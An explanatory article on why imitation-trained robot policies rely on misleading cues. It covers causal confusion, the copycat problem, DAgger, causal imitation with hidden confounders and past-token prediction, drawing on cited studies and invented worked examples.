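# Why robots trained by imitation pick up the wrong object: causal confusion and misleading visual cues

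## What does it mean for a robot to rely on the wrong cue?

Imitation learning is a way to program a robot by showing it what to do. A person steers the arm through a task repeatedly, and a learning algorithm fits a program to the recordings. Arms trained this way sometimes skillfully pick up the wrong object. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) placed three identical white cups in front of a laboratory arm and told it to pick up the one on the left. In eight of ten trials, it went to the middle cup and lifted it. When told to take the cup on the right, it took the middle one in seven trials. The arm's program had learned from 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle cup and one for each of the other two.

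Someone who hadn't heard the instruction would have thought the robot was doing its job. Researchers call such errors causal confusion or shortcut learning, and explaining them starts with what a demonstration contains and what it leaves out.

A demonstration is one recorded run of a task: the camera images, the arm's joint angles and the movement commands, step by step. A policy is the program that comes out of training, and it turns camera images, and often a written instruction, into robot movements. The simplest way to get one is behavioural cloning, which trains the policy to predict the demonstrator's action from what the robot observed at that moment. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, write the objective roughly as

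minimise, over policies π, the average of L(π(o), a)

where o is what the robot has observed so far, a is the movement the person made next, and L is a loss, a number that grows as the policy's output departs from a. The formula has a term for what the person did and no term for why. It has no term for "the right object" either. Reaching for the wrong cup costs something in training only if it changes the movement.

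Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are built on a pretrained model of images and text and take a written instruction. The pretrained model should give them some skill at grounding, which means linking the words of an instruction to the right object in the current image. All policies can face distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the robot meets in use. The object may be new or in a different place, or the request may be one that nobody demonstrated in that scene.

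### The cup and the bowl

*CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez et al., 2025) gives a kitchen example. A person teaches a robot arm to fetch a coffee cup, and in every demonstration a bowl stands next to the cup. The arm could therefore learn to go to the cup or to a place beside the bowl.

In an invented example, the bowl always stands exactly 10 cm to the right of the cup, and positions are measured in centimetres from the left end of the counter. The person's rule is "go to the cup". A second rule is "go 10 cm left of the bowl", and a third averages the positions given by the first two.

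| Layout | Cup | Bowl | Go to the cup | Go 10 cm left of the bowl | Equal blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Demonstration 2 | 45 | 55 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Demonstration 3 | 32 | 42 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| New layout | 20 | 50 | 20 | 40 | 30 |

All three rules reproduce every demonstration, so they all have zero training error. If someone then moves the bowl to 30 cm from the cup, the second rule sends the hand 20 cm too far right and the blend sends it 10 cm too far right. If a sugar tin is where the hand ends up, the robot may well grab it.

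The algebra is short. Call the cup's position c and the bowl's position b, and let k be the weight that a rule puts on the bowl, so that the hand goes to

(1 − k)·c + k·(b − 10).

In the demonstrations, b = c + 10, so the k terms cancel and the answer is c for any value of k. In the new layout, b = c + 30 and the answer is c + 20k, which misses by 20 cm if k = 1 and by 10 cm if k = ½. The demonstrations therefore provide no information about k, even though k determines how far the robot misses once the bowl moves.

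Dai and colleagues give the general version for linear policies. Stack the recorded inputs into a matrix [XY], one row per recorded moment, with the arm's own state in X and the camera observations in Y. Stack the person's actions into U. A linear policy is a matrix of weights W with U = [XY]W. Now let W\* be the person's true weights, and let V be any matrix for which [XY]V = 0. Then

[XY](W\* + V) = [XY]W\* + [XY]V = U.

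So W\* + V fits the data exactly as well as W\*, and there are infinitely many such V. In the kitchen example, each row is (c, b, 1), where the 1 allows for the fixed offset. The true weights are (1, 0, 0), and V is k·(−1, 1, −10) for any number k. A row times V is k·(b − c − 10), which is zero as long as the bowl stays at its fixed offset, b = c + 10.

A thousand more demonstrations with the bowl in its usual place would not resolve the ambiguity, because the product is zero for those rows too. Every one of these rules would also get a perfect score in a test in the same kitchen, with the same bowl in the same position relative to the cup. Dai and colleagues conclude that the missing information has to come from the teacher, who in their method marks the objects that matter.

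The paper states the condition a little loosely, as a non-zero correlation between the inputs, but the algebra needs an exact linear relation. If the bowl had wandered between 9 and 11 cm from the cup, the cup rule would fit strictly better than the bowl rule. The advantage is never more than a centimetre, though, and ordinary unsteadiness in the person's steering can hide it. Exact relations also arise easily when the input is an image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, while 50 demonstrations of 200 steps each would supply only 10,000 rows, so a linear policy on raw pixels would always have many possible V. Real policies are neural networks, but the core of the argument does not need linearity, because two programs that output the same movement at every recorded moment get the same training score, however they compute it.

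The second half of the analysis concerns the number of inputs, and here the paper's conclusion goes further than its derivation supports. Suppose the person's actions contain random variation of size σ, the d input features each have spread s, and there are N samples, with N well above d. The variance of each estimated weight is then about σ²/(N·s²). Dai and colleagues infer that the data needed grows exponentially with d. But the total squared error across all d weights is about d·σ²/(N·s²), so holding it steady takes an N that grows in proportion to d. For images, that is still a lot of data. This problem also differs from the one with the bowl, because more demonstrations do average out the random variation.

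Causal confusion occurs when a policy relies on something that accompanied the demonstrator's action but did not cause it, as when a driving policy brakes because the brake light is on. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right action in the training data but fails once the correlation breaks. Whether a cue is wrong depends on the decision. A person reaching for the cup will steer around the bowl to avoid knocking it over, so the bowl should affect the path of the hand but not where it ends up. Dai and colleagues set this complication aside by assuming that the person acts on the cup alone.

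### Four failures that look alike

A robot arm that fails to fetch the right cup may have chosen the wrong object, fumbled the right one, hit clutter on the way, or received a request that did not specify which cup. Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, separated the first three failures by hand in 611 simulated trials, in which three policies had to pick a target out of a cluttered indoor scene. They counted 157 wrong objects, where the gripper touched or grasped something other than the target; 159 grasping failures, where it touched the target but failed to hold it; and 26 clutter collisions, where it hit something else while moving toward the target. In another 177 trials the gripper touched nothing graspable, and the remaining 92 trials succeeded.

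It takes care to distinguish clutter collisions from wrong-object errors, because a gripper that bumps a neighbouring jar has touched the wrong object whether or not it was reaching for it. Guru and colleagues also had several vision-language models sort the same videos. Of the 26 clutter collisions, Gemini 3.1 labelled 15 as wrong-object errors and only one correctly.

Choosing the wrong object and failing to grasp the right one need different fixes, since better grasping helps only with the second. *FIT-MAC* (2026) reports both failures in a system where a vision-language model picks the target and a separate controller moves the arm. In one trial, the robot was asked for the bowl next to the cookie box, but the model selected the bowl next to the ramekin and the arm grasped it. In another, the robot was asked for the bowl next to the ramekin, and the model selected the correct bowl but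 the gripper repeatedly failed to grasp it.

The *InstructMove* benchmark (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives separate credit for bringing the gripper close to the requested object and for lifting it. Reaching a different object counts as a failure to follow the instruction, and reaching the right one without lifting it counts as a failure of control. One policy, GR00T N1.7, reached the named kind of object in 76 of 100 simulated trials but lifted it in only 17. A 17% success rate alone would have made the policy look barely able to tell objects apart.

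Requests without a clear target are the least studied of the four. Zhao and colleagues tested the policy pi-0.5 on three of them in scenes with six objects: an instruction that named only an "object", an empty instruction, and an instruction that named something absent from the scene. For each, it reached for something in at least 99 of 100 trials and lifted something in about two thirds. Any object satisfies the first instruction, but grasping anything is a mistake with the other two, where the sensible response would be to wait or ask.

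A failure can suggest causal confusion only if the robot moves competently to the wrong object, and even then it may have another cause. In the *FIT-MAC* example, the robot may simply have mistaken one bowl for the other. Showing that a robot relies on a shortcut requires a counterfactual test, which changes the instruction or the layout so that the familiar action becomes wrong. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept a simulated scene the same and changed the request from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce; pi-0.5 grasped the tomato sauce under both instructions.

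The white-cup trials pass this test fairly well. The request was clear enough, since nobody reads "left" as "middle", and the lifts show that the grasping worked. The arm chose the wrong cup in 15 of its 20 trials on the two outer cups, and each time it went to the middle cup, the one with the 20 demonstrations. If it had merely confused left with right, it would sometimes have gone to the opposite end.

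### Which cues can mislead

A neighbouring object, like the bowl, is only one of many possible wrong cues. The simplest is position. If the ketchup was in the same spot in every demonstration, "go to that spot" fits the demonstrations as well as "go to the ketchup" does. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the requested object with another one in simulation. Five of the six VLAs they tested then closed the gripper almost exclusively at the requested object's old spot, on whatever was now there.

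Colour can mislead a policy in the same way. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a lunch-packing task in which a red block replaced a red apple. Policies frequently grasped the block, though pi-0.5 left it alone in 85% of trials. The block had both the apple's colour and its position, so a grasp does not show which cue caused it. Cues often occur together like this, and separating them requires a trial for each.

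A robot can also rely on the background. Dai and colleagues mention an arm that associates picking up a cup with the colour of the clutter behind it. The camera angle can also become a cue if one viewpoint happened to go with one task. Two further cues come from the robot's own body. Most policies receive proprioception, the robot's measurement of its own joint angles and gripper position, and when the demonstrations are similar, the arm's pose alone can largely predict the next movement. The robot's past actions can do the same, because a demonstrator's successive movements resemble one another. Tidying the table doesn't remove these two cues.

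### The benchmark and the policies

Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, the simulated benchmark of Liu and colleagues. It has 130 tasks with 50 demonstrations each, recorded by people steering a simulated Franka Panda arm. The policy receives images from one fixed camera and one on the wrist. Each task in the LIBERO-Object suite involves a different grocery item. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot must pick the correct one of two identical bowls based on location, and in LIBERO-Goal, it must achieve different outcomes with the same objects in the same places. The other 100 tasks mix these demands. Five policies recur, all of them VLAs. Physical Intelligence makes pi-0 and pi-0.5, which use flow matching to refine random noise in steps into a short run of movements. Pi-0.5 had broader training, on robot and non-robot data. OpenVLA-OFT is larger, with 7 billion parameters to pi-0's 3 billion,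 and computes its movements directly. GR00T N1.7 descends from NVIDIA's GR00T N1, which pairs a module that interprets images and instructions with a second network that generates motor commands. SmolVLA is a compact model that Zhang and colleagues include among their six. Researchers usually fine-tune a policy on LIBERO's own demonstrations before testing it, so it has already been trained on the scenes and the tasks that normally go with them.

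## Why can a robot that sees more information perform worse?

The bowl on the kitchen counter can mislead a policy only if the policy sees it. If the bowl is cropped out of the camera image, the policy has only the cup to steer by, so it performs better with less information. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) explained this effect in terms of cause and effect in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. By their own account, they were the first to do so for imitation learning, and their name for it, causal confusion, is still used.

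"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" describes a thought experiment about a car. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings of a human driver. Network A sees the windscreen and the dashboard, while network B sees the same image with the dashboard blacked out. Both fit the recordings well, but on the road B drives well and A does not. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever someone brakes, and A has learned to brake when the light is on.

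An invented example shows how the network learns to rely on the light in training. A recording has 1,000 moments. A pedestrian is in front of the car in ten encounters of ten moments each, and the driver brakes in exactly those 100 moments. The light shows whether the driver was braking one moment earlier, so it comes on and goes off one moment late. The network misjudges whether a pedestrian is there in 5% of moments, both when there is one and when there isn't.

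| Rule | Errors in the recording | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if there seems to be a pedestrian | 50 | 50 errors per 1,000 moments |
| Brake if the light is on | 20 | Never brakes |
| Brake only if both hold | 15 | Never brakes |

The last rule makes 15 errors on the recording, the fewest possible with these two inputs, so a good learner with plenty of data will choose it. A car that follows this rule and starts with the light off will never brake, because the rule brakes only when the light is on, and the light comes on only when the car brakes. A learner that can't see the light can't get below 50 errors on the recording, but it stops for people.

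### Causes, correlates and interventions

De Haan and colleagues use a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. At each moment the policy receives observations X = (X₁, …, Xₙ), and the expert takes an action A. Some observations, like the pedestrian, cause the action, and the others, like the light, are nuisance variables. The previous observations and action, together called Z, have arrows to all the present observations. Z is therefore a confounder, a common cause that makes two things vary together even if neither affects the other. Braking a moment ago turned on the light, and the pedestrian who was there a moment ago is probably still there, so the driver is still braking. The light therefore tends to be on when the driver brakes, though no arrow runs from one to the other. Once the policy drives, its own actions replace the driver's in Z, and the old correlation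 between the light and braking no longer holds.

The remedy starts from a distinction between seeing and doing. p(A | X) describes what the expert does when X happens to take some value, while p(A | do(X)) describes what the expert would do if someone set X by hand, which cuts every arrow leading into X. In the invented recording, the driver brakes in 90 of the 100 moments when the light is on, so p(brake | light on) is 0.9. If a mechanic switched the light on at random moments, the driver would brake in about 10% of them, because that is how often there is a pedestrian. Switching it off at random would also give 10%, so the light has no effect on the driver.

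De Haan and colleagues treat any change in the observations between training and use as an intervention of this kind. A policy that matches p(A | do(X)) would therefore be robust to all such changes. They also prove that matching it requires the correct causal graph, as long as the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies, an assumption called faithfulness.

De Haan and colleagues tested whether recordings alone could reveal the causal graph, which shows which inputs cause the expert's actions. They used MountainCar, a simulated task in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, and added the previous action to the inputs. The two true causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the expert's action, and the previous action shared 0.654, so it looked like as good a cause as the others. The standard test then measures how much information each input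 adds once the past is known. The true causes added only 0.013 and 0.019 bits, while the previous action added 0.027. In this kind of simulator, the past fully determines the present, which violates the test's faithfulness assumption, so the test finds no causes. De Haan and colleagues therefore insist on interventions.

### Adding the previous action

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" tests policies mainly on MountainCar, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In one condition, the policy also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number among its inputs or as a digit in the corner of the game screen. In the other, random noise replaced the extra number, and the game screen was unchanged. Both conditions used the same networks and demonstrations. All the policies predicted the expert's actions on held-out demonstrations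 almost perfectly. As the number of demonstrations grew, the policies without the previous action approached the expert's score, while those with it needed far more demonstrations to get there or never did. In Pong, the policy that saw the digit had lower prediction error but scored worse when it played the game.

The planted digit is artificial, so de Haan and colleagues also reproduce Dequan Wang and colleagues' results from a realistic driving simulator built on the game GTA V. One policy saw an overhead view of the road, and the other also received the car's own recent path.

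| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out data (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

Adding history improved the policy's predictions but cut the distance it drove by 46%. The collision counts vary so much that they add little evidence. Ordinary overfitting does not easily explain the shorter distance, because the policy with history did better on data it had not trained on. The table does not show which part of the history caused the drop. A car's recent path also shows its speed, which a driver needs to know.

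### Searching for the right inputs

De Haan and colleagues repair the problem in two steps. They begin by training one network to act under every possible mask. A mask G is a row of n zeros and ones, one for each input, and the network computes

π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G]),

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so that a zero in the mask hides that input. Every training example comes with a random mask. The result is a single network that contains 2ⁿ policies, each relying on a different subset of the inputs.

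The right mask cannot be reliably identified from the demonstrations alone, so the robot has to experiment. If the task has a score, the robot samples a mask, runs that policy for one episode and records the total reward. A linear regression over the episodes so far estimates how much each input adds to the reward, and masks with higher predicted reward are more likely to be sampled next. If an expert is available, the robot first runs a mixture of the masked policies. The expert then labels only the situations where the policies disagree most, and the search favours masks whose policies match those labels.

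On MountainCar and Hopper, trial runs brought the policy close to the performance it had without the planted action. This took tens of episodes, and the search kept the true causes and dropped the nuisance variable. GAIL, a rival method that trains a policy to produce behaviour a second network cannot distinguish from the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper. Trial runs also worked in the games, and on Pong and UpNDown they fully restored the policy's performance. Expert queries did not work in the games, and De Haan and colleagues suspect this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect measure of how well a policy scores. A more elaborate version, which favoured masks that fit the demonstrations well, gained little over random masks, so the improvement came from the interventions.

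The number of masks doubles with each input. MountainCar has three inputs and eight masks, Hopper has 14 inputs and 16,384 masks, and 30 inputs would give over a billion. The regression avoids trying them all by assuming that each input adds to the reward independently of the others. But even if every mask could be tried, masking would not suit camera images, because the same pixel can show the cup in one frame and the bowl in the next, so it can't be classed as a cause or a nuisance.

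For the games, de Haan and colleagues therefore first trained another network (a β-VAE) to compress each frame into 30 or 50 numbers, ideally one for each independent thing on the screen. This compression lowered the score somewhat. To test what happens when the numbers don't separate the causes properly, they also mixed MountainCar's three inputs with a fixed random rotation, so that each new input combined all three. With the mixed inputs, the reward was −145 instead of −137 after 30 trial episodes, and −165 instead of −140 after 20 expert queries. In a kitchen scene, the compression would need to put the cup and the bowl into different numbers, but nothing in the demonstrations forces it to, since the two always appear together.

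### What asking the expert again can cure

The light and the bowl mislead a policy for different reasons. The driver's own past actions cause the light, so its meaning changes as soon as the policy takes over. The robot's own recent movements can mislead it in the same way. The bowl is there because someone arranged the kitchen that way for the demonstrations, and nothing the policy does will change that. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a physical robot that had to pull a book off a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top, and each movement appeared more often with one background colour.

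The standard fix for the first kind of problem is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which works in rounds. The policy trains on the demonstrations and then runs. An expert labels each situation the policy reached with the action the expert would have taken. These labeled examples go into the training data, and the policy trains again.

One round is enough to fix the invented car's policy. The policy that brakes only if both cues hold never brakes, so the light stays off for all 1,000 moments on the road. The expert marks the 100 moments with a pedestrian as "brake". In the original recording, when the light was off and there seemed to be a pedestrian, braking was right in about 10 moments and wrong in about 45. Once the new moments are added, it is right in about 104 and wrong in about 90. The best rule for the combined data is to brake whenever there seems to be a pedestrian, whether or not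 the light is on.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) restates the theory behind this. If a policy errs in a share ε of situations and a task lasts T steps, the total loss from plain cloning can reach T²ε, because an early error leads to unfamiliar situations, where the policy makes more errors. DAgger's bound is u·T·ε, where u is the most that a single mistake can add to the loss. With 100 steps, an error rate of 0.5% and u = 1, the worst-case loss is 50 for plain cloning and 0.5 for DAgger.

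DAgger alone does not stop the robot from relying on where the bowl usually sits. If the robot practises in the same kitchen, the expert's labels amount to more demonstrations with the bowl in that place, and they help only if somebody moves it.

Labelling also takes a lot of expert effort. De Haan and colleagues report that DAgger needed hundreds of expert labels on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to match the rewards of a policy trained without the planted action, while their mask search used far fewer. Spencer and colleagues note that people find it hard to say moment by moment what they would do while someone else is in control.

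### Is the fault causal at all?

Spencer and colleagues think that de Haan and colleagues misdiagnosed the problem. By definition, the observations X and the expert's action A are confounded only if p(A | do(X)) differs from p(A | X). In de Haan's experiments, the supposed confounder, the previous state and action, is fully recorded, so Spencer and colleagues found no true confounding. This fits the causal graph, in which the past affects the expert's action only through the present observations, all of which the policy sees. With unlimited demonstrations that cover every situation, and a network able to represent the expert, cloning would find the right policy.

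They attribute the problem to too little data or too limited a network. The remaining errors occur mostly on inputs that predict the action well but shift once the policy acts. This is covariate shift, a form of distribution shift in which the inputs change while the right response to each input stays the same.

They support this with new experiments. With 25 expert demonstrations and careful training, plain cloning on MountainCar scored −107.8 against the expert's −99.6, and adding the previous action did not lower the score (−105.4). Their other results are less clear. Adding the previous action lowered the average from 3,353 to 2,919 on a simulated four-legged "ant" and from 5,349 to 4,451 on a two-legged walker, but the spread between runs is large enough that either drop could be chance. They did not report a version with the previous action for Hopper or the Atari games, which made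 up four of de Haan's five tasks. So they showed that the effect can disappear with better training on an easy task, but not that it always does.

The objection also depends on the demonstrations covering every situation. Demonstrations from a kitchen where the bowl never moves do not, however many there are. For a robot trained on them, "covariate shift" and "causal confusion" describe the same failure, and both sides would agree that the recordings are not enough to determine which rule is right.

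They do recommend different remedies. Spencer and colleagues say that collecting more data is enough if the network can represent the expert. If it cannot, and the robot reaches situations that the expert never visited, the only remedy is to ask the expert further questions. If it cannot, but the expert at least occasionally visits every situation the robot will reach, a simulator can show where the policy tends to go, and training can give more weight to the demonstrations from those situations, with no new labels. They prove that the error then grows only in proportion to T, but they did not demonstrate a gain in practice, because cloning already did so well on the standard benchmarks that there was little room to improve.

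Spencer and colleagues agree with de Haan on one case, in which cloning fails even with unlimited data because something unrecorded affects both the observations and the expert's action. The invented car is such a case, because the driver sees pedestrians perfectly and the network does not. If the network also recognized them perfectly, the pedestrian rule would make no errors and the light would add no information. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) also explains the brake-light example this way, with the road hazard as the hidden common cause of the braking and the light.

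### When the expert sees more than the robot

In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022, first presented in 2020), Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim worked out when imitation is possible despite hidden causes. Cloning is valid if the learner sees everything that affects the expert's action. Spencer and colleagues rely on that theorem. But a learner that sees less can copy the expert perfectly and still fail.

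In one example, a drone films cars on a motorway from above. The drivers respond to the tail light of the car in front, but the drone cannot see that light. In a simplified version, the visible traffic situation Z, the tail light L and the driver's action X are each 0 or 1. The right action is X = Z if the light is on and the opposite if it is off, and the driver always gets it right. But the light is on half the time whatever Z is, so the driver seems to choose at random in the footage. A clone that perfectly reproduces the filmed behaviour also chooses at random, and it scores 0.5 while the driver scores 1.

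Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim give an exact test of whether a robot can imitate the expert from the inputs it sees, provided the causal graph is known. The test is to remove the arrows leading out of the action and check whether some set of visible inputs accounts for every remaining connection between the action and the outcome. If such a set exists, the robot can imitate the expert by cloning from those inputs alone. If not, the graph alone doesn't guarantee that imitation is possible, though it sometimes still is, depending on the probabilities in the data.

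Their theory assumes that the robot cannot recover the hidden fact. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) points out that a robot can sometimes work it out during the task. The paper's example is a game with five levers, one of which is correct for the whole episode. The expert knows which one, while the learner gets only an unreliable signal of "right" or "wrong" after each pull.

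Suppose that the expert pulls the correct one of five levers 90% of the time, and that the signal is inaccurate 40% of the time. The learner starts by pulling a lever at random, which has a 20% chance of being correct. A cloned policy was trained only on histories of the expert's pulls, so it treats this pull as the expert's and assigns the lever a 90% chance of being correct. A "wrong" signal lowers that only to 86%. If the policy pulls the same lever again and gets "wrong" again, the odds it assigns to that lever rise 24-fold, because the pull counts as stronger evidence for the lever (0.9 against 0.025) than the signal does against it (0.4 against 0.6).

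In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, the cloned policy repeated its first choice forever under some settings of the game. Even after 2,000 steps, it was right in one episode out of five. A learner that did not count its own choices as evidence matched the expert in every setting where the signal carried any information. Swamy and colleagues found the same pattern with simulated running robots whose target speed only the expert knew. Giving the policy the last five steps of history made cloning perform worse but did not harm DAgger.

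So DAgger can also cope with hidden information if the hidden fact stays fixed for the episode, the history eventually reveals it, and early mistakes can be repaired. For example, the last condition fails if a robot finds out which glass was wanted by dropping the wrong one.

Hidden causes can also affect the recorded actions. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, gives the example of a pilot who flies a quadcopter in a steady wind. The recording contains the heading the craft took, not the one the pilot intended, so a policy that copies it will reproduce the drift in other weather. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, remove such drift with a technique from econometrics that uses an instrument, a quantity that influences the robot's state but is unrelated to the noise. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025),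 in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, use the earlier part of each recording as the instrument. Their method handles both facts that only the expert sees and noise that neither the expert nor the robot sees. Neither method needs further help from the expert after the recordings are made, but both fail if the noise lasts long enough to affect the instrument too.

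In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) had a simulated ant walk through a maze in an invisible wind. The expert knew which way its body faced, but the learner had only a compass, which the wind disturbed, and the wind changed after training. They trained four algorithms, each with and without the compass. With the compass, none of the four ever reached the goal in either of two mazes. Without it, they succeeded in 74% to 91% of runs in the smaller maze and 7% to 59% in the larger one, where the expert managed 88% and 56%. The difference was smaller for a simulated humanoid in a milder disturbance, where plain cloning improved only from 5.4% to 10.4%.

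Three of the four algorithms practise in the simulator while they train, but this did not help because the wind was the same as in the demonstrations. In that wind, the versions with the compass scored about as well as those without, and sometimes better. Tagor and colleagues did not test DAgger, but an expert who labels situations in the same wind would be in the same position as one who labels them in the same kitchen.

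Tagor and colleagues' method works because it leaves out the compass, a choice based on a causal graph that the researchers supplied. They name the need for this graph as a limitation. A graph of a kitchen would need separate entries for the cup and the bowl, but a camera supplies only pixels. Another limitation they name is the assumption that a hidden cause has only a brief influence, ten steps or fewer in their experiments. They say persistent hidden goals break this assumption, and a demonstrator who has a particular cup in mind but never mentions it has such a goal.

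## How can a robot's own recent movements mislead it?

In most of their 2019 experiments, de Haan and colleagues had to give the policy the demonstrator's previous action to make it go wrong. A robot that receives its last few camera images can work out its previous action from them. If the gripper is 1 cm further left than it was one frame ago, the last command was to move left, and the next one probably is too. The policy may then repeat its previous action because the demonstrator's successive actions were similar. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named this the "copycat problem" in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*.

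In an invented demonstration of 100 steps, a person guides a robot arm sideways to a cup, lowers its hand, closes the gripper, lifts the cup, and carries it away. Each movement takes 20 steps, so the action changes four times. A rule that always repeats the previous action is right on 96 of the 100 steps, if the first step counts as right. But when the robot follows this rule on its own, the previous action is the robot's instead of the person's. It starts by moving sideways, so it keeps moving sideways past the cup and never lowers its hand.

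Now suppose a second policy chooses each movement from the camera image and errs on 6 of the 100 steps. It might well fetch the cup, but the copying rule would have a lower error both in training and on held-out demonstrations. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* that copying has the lower error whenever the share of steps on which the expert's action changes (here 4%) is smaller than the training error of the policy that would perform best (here 6%). This is more likely when demonstrators move steadily, which lowers the first number, or when the policy learns from camera images or noisy demonstrations, which raise the second. The researchers concede that the argument is not rigorous, since some third policy could beat both.

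### Reading the last action out of the observations

In the 2020 experiments, the policies controlled six simulated bodies, such as a two-legged walker, and received only the joint positions at the current and previous moments, not any actions. To measure how much the policies copied their own earlier actions, Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. The network's error was lower on the cloned policies' runs than on the expert's in all six tasks. On the walker, it was 0.0046 for the cloned policies and 0.0247 for the expert. The policies therefore behaved more repetitively than the expert, and some simulated cheetahs never started to run.

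In a second measurement, a network was trained to predict the previous action of a one-legged hopper. Its error was 0.00038 when it was given the policy's internal features and the next action, compared with 0.0050 when it was given the next action alone. So the policy had extracted the previous action from two sets of joint positions. Including the earlier positions still raised the reward in five of the six tasks, because speed can be calculated from two sets of positions.

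Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, showed that recent movement can also mislead a policy that drives from camera images in a simulator. They took moments when the car was moving and the policy had chosen to keep going, and replaced all the past frames with copies of the current one. This made the car appear to have been standing still, although the road ahead was the same. In 40.88% of these cases, the policy switched to stopping.

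### Early remedies

The 2020 remedy removes information about the previous action from the policy's internal summary of the history. During training, a second network learns to recover the previous action from that summary, and the policy is penalized when it succeeds. Since successive actions overlap, removing everything about the previous one would also remove useful information. The second network therefore also receives the next action, so the policy is penalized only for information about the previous action that the next action doesn't already provide. The walker's reward rose from 592 to 1,296, but the method did not significantly improve results with images.

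The 2021 remedy gives more weight in training to the moments when the expert's action changes. If each of the four changes in the invented demonstration counts five times, the copying rule's penalty rises from 4 to 20, while the camera policy's penalty stays at 6 if its errors fall on other steps. In the driving simulator, the weighting raised the success rate of a policy with history from 33% to 43%, but a policy that saw only the current image and the car's speed also reached 43%. Without the speed reading, the weighted policy with history reached 37%, compared with 26% for the unweighted one and 9% for a policy that saw only a single image. Weights that were too large made the car drift out of its lane.

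Chuang and colleagues instead train a separate part of the network to predict only the change in the action, and combine its features with the current image. Copying the previous action doesn't help predict that change. In tests in dense traffic, on 25 routes in four kinds of weather, the number of completed drives rose from 34 to 52, compared with 42 for the weighting method.

### Past-token prediction

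Most recent robot arms use policies that predict a sequence of movements at once, called an action chunk. Many of these are diffusion policies, which build each chunk from random noise, as pi-0 does. In the invented demonstration, a policy that has to predict 50 steps ahead gains much less by copying its previous action, because that action stays right for at most 19 of those steps.

Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, asked whether such policies still copy. They trained a small network to predict the next action from earlier ones, once on the expert's demonstrations and once on the policy's own runs, and divided the errors:

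ratio = error on the expert's demonstrations / error on the policy's runs

If the errors are 0.02 and 0.01, the ratio is 2, and the policy's actions depend on its past actions more than the expert's do. If they are 0.02 and 0.2, the ratio is 0.1, and the policy's actions depend too little on its past actions. On three simulated tasks, older policies that predict actions directly by regression had ratios above 1. Diffusion policies had ratios between about 0.01 and 0.1, behaving as if they had hardly used the 16 steps of history they received.

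The remedy, past-token prediction, trains the policy to output its past actions along with its future ones, so it has to retain information about what it has done. To save memory, the image-processing part of the network first trains on short histories and then stays fixed. While the robot runs, the policy can generate several candidate action chunks and pick the one whose predicted past actions best match those the arm took. Choosing among five candidates raised the success rate by about 5% on three hard tasks.

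The table gives average success rates over six simulated tasks, two of which require the robot to remember something from earlier in the episode.

| Type of policy | Last two frames | 16 steps of history | 16 steps with past-token prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 50% | 17% | 81% |
| Regression | 31% | 65% | 68% |

History hurt the diffusion policies but helped the regression policies, even though the regression policies' ratio suggested that they were the ones copying their past actions. On the three tasks where Torne and colleagues measured the ratio, history raised the regression policies' average success from 27% to 56%. A ratio above 1 therefore does not prove that a policy has a harmful habit. A ratio below 1 is also hard to interpret, because a failing robot moves unpredictably whatever the cause of the failure. Training the policy to predict more past actions gave better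 evidence, since it raised both the ratio and the success rate.

Torne and colleagues tested diffusion policies on real robot arms in four tasks where the current image isn't enough to choose the right action, such as swapping one mug for another or moving exactly two scoops. Policies without history had an average success rate of 15%, those with plain history scored near zero on three of the four tasks, and those with past-token prediction averaged 70%. The policies without history often replaced the wrong object or miscounted scoops, while those with plain history missed grasps and placed things inaccurately.

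### Keeping only the key moments

Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, attribute the trouble with using history to demonstrations that cover too few of the possible histories. For example, a robot putting two spoons of sugar in a cup of coffee might miss the spoon three times before succeeding. Its recent images then don't resemble any demonstration, although the task is at the same stage as if it had succeeded the first time. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and near-perfect demonstrations include few of them.

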